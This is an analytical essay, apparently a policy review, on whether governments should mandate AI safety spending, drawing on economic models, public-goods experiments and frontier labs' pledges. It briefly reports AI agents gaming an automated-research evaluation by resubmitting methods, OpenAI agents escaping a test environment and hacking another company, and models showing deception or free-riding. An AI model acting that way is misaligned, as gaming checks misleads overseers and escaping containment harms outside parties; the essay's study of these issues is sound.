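The $10 million figure reflects risks to individuals, such as car accidents. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that governments value preventing extinction as highly as the sum of all the individual lives. She tests this with asteroid defence. She estimates, generously, that the United States has spent $3 billion on it, and guesses that this cut the chance of losing the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at $0.75 million each, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model.

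If $0.75 million were the right value, removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $7,500 per person, or about 0.4 percent of GDP a year over 20 years. But the asteroid budget only shows what Congress chose to pay. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. She suggests that the public may find it hard to judge whether spending on very unlikely disasters is adequate. She notes that most countries spend almost nothing on asteroid defence, although an asteroid could land anywhere. This looks like free-riding, and it supports premise 2.

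### Who should give up the computing power

Developers need chips as well as money for safety research, and those chips have other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. As in Gan's race model, the developer needs 18 months to reach its most advanced AI. A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe, but may reduce service to customers by only a limited amount and may delay each new capability by no more than 12 months.

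Taking computing power for safety work from customers gives them less service in the meantime but keeps new capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, so safety researchers have longer to learn before each more dangerous system arrives. Near the regulator's best customer-funded plan, a unit of extra safety compute reduces danger about 25 percent more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers. However, customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the 18 months of work are finished.

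The choice depends largely on whether customers could use those chips. The table shows how much cumulative hazard (the running total of danger from the previous section) each source removes per unit of service customers lose.

| After the research is finished | Customers give up compute | Capability research gives up compute |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 0.084 | 0.062 |
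| Customers can use none of them | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the first case, the computing power for extra safety should come from the share customers would use, and in the second, some should also come from capability research. The answer changes at the point where customers could use 63.5 percent of the developer's computing power after the research is finished.

The best source of compute for safety also depends on how the developer already uses its chips. A developer that puts most of them into capability research loses little speed by giving up a few. Once that share exceeds 64 percent, the extra safety compute should come from capability research even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial statements that the company spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, and concludes that its extra safety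 compute should come from capability research. But the other 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below the threshold. The result also depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly extra service loses value to customers.

### Why early spending is worth more

Gan's main comparison allows customers to lose up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. Putting a constant 14.8 percent of computing power into safety reaches this limit and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the developer instead puts more than a third into safety at first and reduces the share to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, customers lose the same amount but the probability falls to 51 percent.

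Early safety work is worth more because its lessons reduce all the danger that comes later. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. A law could capture most of the benefit by requiring a safety share of about 26 percent early on and 5 percent afterwards, which brings the probability down to 52 percent. A mandate with one fixed share for all years would miss this benefit.

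The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. The 75 percent starting risk is the same borrowed assumption as in Gan's race model. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25 percent, which the same kind of policy reduces to 14 percent. Both results cut cumulative hazard roughly in half because Gan assumes safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause to cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, or from 25 to 10 percent in the milder case. Like the race models, this model therefore does not test premise 4, but it is useful for comparing ways to use a given allowance.

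Two other assumptions make the policy look better than a real mandate might be. The first is that the danger ends after 18 months. If it continued, a constant safety share with the same cost to customers would leave a 99 percent risk of catastrophe. The second is that the developer has no rival, so it doesn't speed up its capability research when its safety share rises, whereas the labs in Gan's race model did.

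The model includes a case in which premise 4 is false. If a developer learned nothing from safety research, moving a constant share of its computing power from capability research to safety research would increase the risk, because the developer would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability. A law requiring this shift could then do harm as well as waste computing power.

### Whether more spending buys more safety

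Both calculations depend on how much risk an extra dollar or chip devoted to safety removes. Researchers can't observe this directly for a catastrophe that has never happened. The available evidence is about the people who do safety work and their progress on problems they can measure.

Skilled AI safety researchers have been scarce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. If the United States spent 1 percent of its GDP on their work, that would be more than $500 million a year per person. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, even at organisations that have the funding. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before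 quality suffers. A large mandate that took effect quickly could therefore raise salaries and lower standards before it produced much more research.

AI systems that do safety research may relieve this shortage. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They had AI agents work on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the ordinary result and the result of training on correct answers. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

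Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

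Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. The comparison favours the agents because only they could test and revise their methods. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is due to luck.

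In a trial closer to commercial practice, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The corrected version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training.

These results support premise 4 for faults that a test can score, because a developer can then use computing power to improve safety without hiring many more people. But if fixing known faults is this cheap, most of the money from a large mandate would have to go towards problems that are harder to measure, where the returns are unknown. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target when a fault is new or too rare to have a test. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked independently for days, which makes every experiment slow and expensive, so safety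 could still improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases but note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Setting a minimum without knowing the returns

If nobody knows how much risk safety spending removes, any required sum may look arbitrary. Lashkari asks whether it is clear what the investment would include, since many proposals for reducing the risk would also change how developers build AI. He still praises Jones for attempting the calculation and says a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem.

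Jones concedes that he can't name the exact figure, but told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". This is a reasonable answer to uncertainty about the ideal amount, because if the first dollars do the most good and are clearly worth spending, a government can require more than developers now spend without knowing where to stop. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that even the first dollars achieve little. That possibility is one reason the best amount was zero in a third of Jones's simulations.

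The uncertainty is therefore a better argument against a large fixed percentage than against any minimum. A government could start with a modest requirement, make developers publish what their safety work achieved, and raise the minimum if the results justified it. But in Gan's model early spending is worth the most, so a government that waits for evidence about returns before raising the minimum gives up some of the benefit.

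## What experiments show about voluntary and compulsory contributions

In formal models, developers follow their own interests without error or sentiment. Experiments can test how people behave under similar incentives when they play for real money. Most use a version of the public goods game, in which each member of a small group receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. In a typical four-player version, a token in the pot pays every member half of what a kept token pays its owner. Contributing a token therefore doubles its value to the group but halves its value to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

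Real players start out more generous, typically giving 40 to 60 percent of their tokens, as Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2014) report in *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*. Contributions then decline, and about 70 percent of players give nothing in the last round. Many players are willing to cooperate as long as others do, and give less when others give little. Premise 2 therefore needs a small correction, because many people do contribute voluntarily at first but tend to stop when nothing protects them from free-riders.

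### Letting players punish each other

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, tested whether players could enforce cooperation themselves. Groups of four played six rounds of the ordinary game and six rounds in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed what. Each unit spent on punishment cost its target three. The groups changed after every round, so punishers could not gain from any improvement in the people they punished, but many players punished free-riders anyway. Contributions rose quickly in the rounds with punishment and fell in the rounds without it. An earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), also kept some groups together throughout, and contributions in those groups came close to the maximum when punishment was allowed.

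In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 players choose between a group with punishments and rewards and a group without them. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but nearly everyone had joined it by the end of 30 rounds. Seven laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants, and five reproduced the result. People who dislike the idea of sanctions may come to prefer them after seeing how a group does without them, and a company might similarly lobby for a rule that binds it.

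These experiments are slight evidence against premise 1, because individual players changed how others behaved by paying to punish them. An employee who resigns in protest or a user who cancels a subscription is attempting something similar. But the players knew exactly what everyone had contributed, and the target of a punishment lost three times what the punisher paid. Few users have either advantage over an AI company.

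Punishment by other players can also be misdirected, since some players punish those who contribute generously. In a later experiment that Fehr co-authored, such punishment almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions. This result gives some support to leaving sanctions to a public authority.

### Whether a floor raises the total

A legal minimum does not necessarily increase contributions. Suppose a player would give three tokens anyway and the experimenter makes two of them compulsory. The player can then give just one voluntarily, and the total is still three. Economists call this drop in voluntary giving crowding-out. Additionality is the part of the required contribution that the player would not have made without the requirement.

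Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested whether compulsory contributions displace voluntary ones. The experiment put 108 economics students in groups of three and gave each student seven tokens. The payoffs made it best for selfish players to give three each, although the group would have earned most if everyone had given six. Students with no compulsory contribution gave 2.78 tokens on average. When two tokens were compulsory, the average total, including those two, was 3.35, whether Andreoni presented them as already given or as an explicit minimum.

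Requiring two tokens therefore raised the average contribution by only 0.57 tokens, so 71.5 percent of the requirement replaced voluntary giving. Without the floor, students gave nothing in about 9 percent of their choices and one token in about 7 percent. Raising those choices to two tokens would by itself add about 0.25 to the average. The rest of the increase came from students who gave more than they had to. They gave four tokens or more in 39 percent of choices with the floor, compared with 26 percent without it. Andreoni suggests that generous people give more freely when a floor limits how far others can take advantage of them.

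Keser and her colleagues asked how the burden should be divided. They put 160 students at the University of Göttingen into groups of four for 25 rounds. One member of each group received 10 tokens per round, two received 15 and one received 20. All three types of floor required 24 of the group's 60 tokens. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported averages for the first 20 rounds and for all 25.

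| Compulsory minimum | Average group contribution, rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | about 20 |
| 6 tokens from every player | 38.7 | about 34 |
| 40% of every player's tokens | 40.2 | about 38 |
| 2 from the poorest, 6 from the middle two, 10 from the richest | 44.7 | about 39 |

In the first 20 rounds, players cut their voluntary giving by 65 to 90 percent of the amount the floors required. Only the progressive floor, which took a larger share from richer players, raised total contributions by a statistically significant amount. With just ten groups for each arrangement, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. Still, the results suggest that a law requiring safety spending may do less if it sets a flat sum or a flat percentage than if the percentage rises with the size of the developer.

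The floors were much more useful in the last five rounds. Players knew the game was about to end, so they had little reason to keep up a reputation for cooperating. Groups without a floor gave about 20 tokens, while groups with one gave much more. An AI race could have a similar final stage, in which a company expects the next system to settle the outcome and no longer cares how rivals will respond. A floor might then be worth having, even if it looked redundant while companies were cooperating.

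Keser and colleagues deliberately set their minimums below what players were already giving. A minimum above that level must raise the total if everyone obeys it. A minimum of 45 tokens, for example, would have exceeded every average in the table. Crowding-out is therefore mainly an objection to low minimums. If developers spend far less than a third of their research budgets on safety, a law requiring a third would add a lot even if every company spent only the minimum. A cautious first step, such as a minimum close to current spending, could add almost nothing.

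### How far crowding-out varies

Estimates of how much compulsory contributions crowd out voluntary ones differ widely. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* (Chan, Godby and colleagues, 1998) tested two sizes of compulsory contribution, and Keser and colleagues cite its published version as further evidence that compulsory minimums raise total contributions. But *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found that almost all of the compulsory contribution replaced voluntary giving.

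The description of a payment can matter as much as its size. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, gave people $20 to divide with a charity of their choice. Some started with $18 for themselves and $2 for the charity, others with $15 and $5, and all could then give more. When the experimenters just announced the starting amounts, people gave about as much extra whether the charity had started with $2 or $5, so there was almost no crowding-out. When the experimenters said they had taxed the $20 and passed the tax to the charity, crowding-out was nearly complete, even though the payoffs were identical. An AI company's managers might likewise treat a mandate as a target to exceed or as a tax that settles their obligations, though nobody has tested this on them.

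The effect of a safety levy also depends on how its recipients behave. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* summarises research by Andreoni on more than 8,000 American charities. Private donations fell by about three quarters of the value of government grants, but 70 percent of this fall happened because the charities changed their fundraising. Independent safety groups that received levy money might also put less effort into fundraising, and the levy would then increase their budgets by less than it collected.

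### When inspectors check only some players

In these experiments, the computer took the compulsory tokens, so nobody could break the rule. Keser and colleagues also describe research by Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova on requirements that players could ignore. Galbiati and Vertova told groups of six how much each member ought to contribute, then inspected players at random and penalised or rewarded them. The expected penalty was too small to make obedience profitable, but higher requirements still slowed the decline in contributions.

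In a follow-up experiment, Galbiati and Vertova separated the stated requirement from the penalties. Weak penalties alone had no significant effect, and a high requirement alone raised contributions moderately. The two together supported high contributions. This is mildly encouraging for premise 3, because a law with imperfect inspections might achieve more than its expected fine would alone.

But the effect may not last. Nadine Riedel and Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch ran a similar experiment with pairs of players. Requirements raised contributions in the early rounds, but by the end contributions were no longer distinguishable from those of players without a requirement. Players who faced higher requirements were also more likely to ignore them. A developer that found a safety requirement expensive would have the same reason to look for ways around it, and could hire lawyers to help.

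### When everyone loses if the group falls short

In an ordinary public goods game, each extra token contributed brings some benefit. AI risk may be different, because crossing a threshold of danger, even slightly, could mean that everyone loses everything. Manfred Milinski and colleagues built a game with a threshold in 2008 to study climate change. Groups of six students received €40 each and could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

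A player who contributed the fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. At the highest risk, a player who gave nothing had a 10 percent chance of keeping €40 if the group missed the target, which is worth €4 on average. Cooperation was in everyone's interest, yet only five of the ten groups that faced this risk reached the target. One of ten succeeded at a risk of 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent. Popular Science (2008) reported a fifty-fifty chance that humans will cooperate on the climate, but that is true only of the groups at the highest risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of AI agents in this type of game, also summarises the human evidence as showing that groups succeed mostly when the risk is high.

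Players in Milinski's game knew how much they needed to collect. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups almost always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold for it, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

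Uncertainty about how much a group must contribute to prevent a disaster can turn a game in which players need only trust one another into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten players would each lose €20 in a disaster, and a token costs €1. If the group needs 150 tokens to prevent the disaster and already has 149, the player who buys the last one saves himself €20. But suppose the group might need any number from 101 to 200, all equally likely. Each token in that range then lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 20 cents to the player who buys it and €2 to the group. He does better to keep his euro, even though the group would gain if he spent it.

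In a follow-up study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the tipping point was below a certain level and fail when it was above that level. Their results strongly supported the prediction.

Developers don't know how capable an AI system can become before it is too dangerous to control, and their estimates differ enormously. This uncertainty weakens the hope from Fudenberg and Koh's model that fear of a large enough disaster would hold companies back, because firms in that model face no danger until capability passes a definite limit. It also supports premise 2, even for companies that the disaster would harm. Science 2.0 reports that Barrett advised climate negotiators to use trade restrictions or technology standards instead. Although no law can reveal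 where the danger from AI begins, a legislature can give companies something known to coordinate on by setting a definite requirement and a penalty for missing it. Meeting that requirement might still not prevent the disaster.

### People and AI agents in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a race. The 340 who finished the experiment each earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

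Winners then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60. They found no difference between the two, but people did take more risks when the maximum was 10 percent.

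The payoffs help explain this, because being slightly less careful than a careful rival was very profitable. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always chose safety would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose unsafe development just once, that player would win the whole prize and earn about 99 points on average at the 90 percent maximum, or 103 at 60 percent.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high after the rival had done so. The evidence that falling behind caused people to take risks is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the main analysis, that link was statistically significant in only one version, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen safety. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed,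 and caution that the patterns may not be causal.

If people take risks because their rivals do, a rule that restrains both sides could remove much of their reason for taking them. The experiment didn't include such a rule, so it supports premise 2 but doesn't test whether one would work. In the experiment, a setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real accident could harm many others.

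*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in the same race. Over the first five rounds, humans chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each AI model's choices stayed within a fairly narrow range, while humans varied widely.

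These figures are weak evidence of how AI companies would behave, and may not even show what the agents were trying to do. When Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. Changing the labels on the choices could also change its behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. Results like these matter more for companies that let AI agents make decisions than for predicting what human managers will do.

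### From students to companies

Laboratory groups resemble frontier developers in one respect, since both have only a few members, who can watch one another and respond. The small stakes may also matter less than they seem to, because players in related games have paid to reward and punish others when the stakes approached three months' income.

Motive is a larger difference between the experiments and companies. Students who give more than they must may enjoy being generous or dislike letting down their group. Managers may feel the same, but they also answer to investors. If a company invests in safety only because it is profitable, a legal minimum below its current spending adds nothing, since that spending already counts toward the minimum. A higher minimum adds the full difference. Crowding-out would then be worse than in the experiments under a weak mandate, but no obstacle under a strong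 one.

The findings about thresholds probably carry over better, because they depend more on incentives than on generosity. A profit-seeking company has at least as much reason as a student to hold back when its own contribution barely changes the chance of disaster. But companies can negotiate, sign contracts and hire experts to estimate the danger, which players in most of these games could not do.

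Laboratory experiments are least informative about premise 3, because players, like the companies in the formal models, cannot relabel other spending as a contribution.

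## What users, employees and companies have achieved without a mandate

Unlike the players in these experiments, AI companies have customers and staff who can put pressure on them. Several have also made public promises about safety, though no law requires them to spend a set amount on it. Their conduct since 2023 is the most direct evidence on premises 1 and 2.

### Users who switch

The clearest case of users punishing an AI company came in early 2026. OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which wanted guarantees against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT spread online. TechCrunch, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a day. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart. Within days,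 OpenAI changed the contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans.

Premise 1 is too strong if it means that users never achieve anything. But OpenAI's own employees were also protesting, and the campaign had unusual advantages. Users objected to a single contract and could easily download a similar product, and OpenAI could respond by rewriting a few lines. Users would find it much harder to press for twice as much safety research, because they couldn't tell whether the company had complied.

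Users also have little leverage because there are so many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If a million of them left one company on the same day, they would make up about one in 700 of all these users, and most would probably switch to another developer in the same race.

Customers also can't boycott a model that isn't on sale yet, so some of the danger is beyond their influence. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most dangerous models are the ones that companies are still training and testing internally. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, gives the example of OpenAI's AI agents, which broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked another company.

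### Employees who speak out or leave

Employees know much more than users about what happens inside a company, but they haven't always been free to talk about it. In a 2024 letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone outside the companies. A few weeks earlier, public criticism had led OpenAI to tell former employees that it would not enforce agreements forbidding them to criticise the company.

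A much larger group of employees published a joint statement on 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories at first, and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison gave the number as 1,324 in early August. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They don't ask for an immediate slowdown or for more spending on safety.

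It is hard to see the statement as pressure on company leaders from employees or users. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording.

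The statement is better evidence for premise 2. Its signatories write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They know their own incentives better than any outsider, though believing in this pressure is also convenient for an executive who would rather keep going. And OpenAI did stop alone at least once. Altman said the summer's break-in, whose victims included the AI platform Hugging Face, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. By then the danger was a problem for OpenAI itself, which is when the theory of externalities predicts a company will act.

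Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have seen it as closer to a stag hunt, where knowing that others are willing to slow down can be enough for a company to do the same. He signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

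Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly," in a post that had 104 million views, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

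Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman then made a similar promise. The timing suggests Coxon had some influence, but Carson notes that Amodei cited the hacking incident as one of his reasons. The resignation may have hastened a decision Anthropic was already considering.

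Other departures are harder to connect to any change. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. The company brought in outside assessors in November, but Altman had already promised that in September.

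In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, urged safety-minded staff to quit. A wave of departures could hurt a company that struggles to replace skilled researchers. But if only the most careful people leave, those who remain will be less careful on average, and nobody like Hubinger will be there to agree publicly with the next person who quits. Individual employees have more influence than individual users, but so far they have used it mostly to win promises of openness, and there is no sign that they have changed how much any company spends on safety.

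### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise by any company to commit a specific amount of resources to safety. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

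OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while the company's total kept growing. If OpenAI had ten times as much computing power by the end of the pledge period, the pledge would come to only 2 percent of it. People often overstate the pledge. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, for example, describes it as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute budget.

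OpenAI seems not to have delivered even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing power never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. It was also unclear how the company should spread the total over the four years, so it could always say that most of it would come later.

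Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike moved to Anthropic.

The team produced useful work in that time, including early research on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, a problem on which Anthropic's AI agents later made rapid progress. Even so, this is about the worst result supporters of voluntary spending could have feared. OpenAI had announced a specific figure, appointed respected leaders and attracted wide publicity, but nobody outside the company could check what the team received.

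The episode only partly supports premise 2. Haykel blames commercial pressure, and gives a second example from 2024, when OpenAI reportedly rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to stay ahead of competitors. A later internal analysis found that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion. But people at OpenAI may also have disagreed about whether the superalignment team's research was worth the chips, and a company with no rivals could have had the same disagreement. The episode shows more clearly, for premise 3, that a law requiring a percentage has to state what it is a percentage of, over what period, and who will check.

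### Promises to governments

Companies have also made joint promises, which should be easier to keep because rivals accept the same burden. In 2023 the Biden administration announced the *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which 16 companies eventually accepted. The document covers testing by outsiders, protection against theft, public reports on new models and safety research, but doesn't set an amount of research. It applies only to models more powerful than each company's best at the time, and the companies intended it to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

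Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. Protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was one of the few commitments in which the companies explicitly promised to invest, but the average score for it was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros could reflect secrecy rather than neglect, because a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security arrangements.

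At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks, and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits. Many of them published the frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

The quality of these frameworks is less impressive. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Competition can't fully explain this gap, because writing a clearer plan takes a developer little time or computing power. But a precise framework is easier to violate, which gives companies a reason to stay vague.

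Some companies have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the danger. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy, which had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

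Premise 2 predicts both changes, since a promise to be careful alone is expensive to keep. They are also consistent with a suggestion by AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, that when a safety measure would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, the company should commit to it on condition that the others do the same. The company should also explain what assurance it would need, according to AI Lab Watch. OpenAI does the opposite in its clause, telling rivals when it might lower its standards without offering to raise them if rivals raise theirs.

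### How much companies spend

Despite these promises, outsiders still know very little about what share of its resources any developer devotes to safety. Few figures are public, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it refers to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's superalignment team, over four years | Promised, reportedly not delivered |
| At least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic's planned investment in capacity for outside evaluation | Disclosed plan |
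| 600 full-time workers | Technical AI safety worldwide in 2025 | Estimate |
| 1–3% of publications | Share of AI research papers about safety | Estimate |
| 5% of compute | Safety share of each lab in Gan's models | Assumption |
| 4% of pre-tax income | Spending by a fictional company in Haykel's proposal | Illustration |

The $1 billion figure comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also says that Accenture, a consulting firm, expects to invest at least as much. Anthropic's part works out to at least $200 million a year. That is a large sum for evaluation, but it excludes the company's own safety research, and Anthropic describes it as an expectation. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited the estimate for publications in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). That estimate is a poor guide to companies' budgets because they keep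 much of their work unpublished.

None of these figures shows how much a typical frontier developer spends. Haykel says developers spend substantially more on making AI capable than on making it safe, which is very likely true, but he doesn't say how much more.

A mandated minimum below current spending may add almost nothing, as the contribution experiments showed. Without knowing what companies spend now, a legislature can't tell whether a minimum of 5 percent would double safety work or change nothing. Companies could publish that figure voluntarily, although each would have to decide what counts as safety.

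### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies' decision to give outside evaluators access is the best evidence that they can do better voluntarily. AI Lab Watch once listed "anything concrete on using external auditors" among the good promises no company had made. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outsiders who would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not others did.

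Altman's matching pledge shows that one company's move can change what a rival promises, so a single company has more influence than premise 1 implies. The exchange also counts a little against premise 2, because competition did not stop either company from promising more openness. It fits the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals follow a credible commitment, better than it fits Gan's. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested placing evaluators inside companies as a guard against secret racing. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so rivals can copy it fairly easily.

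The two companies have kept the promise to different degrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun receiving employee-like access. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can ask for redactions but has no veto.

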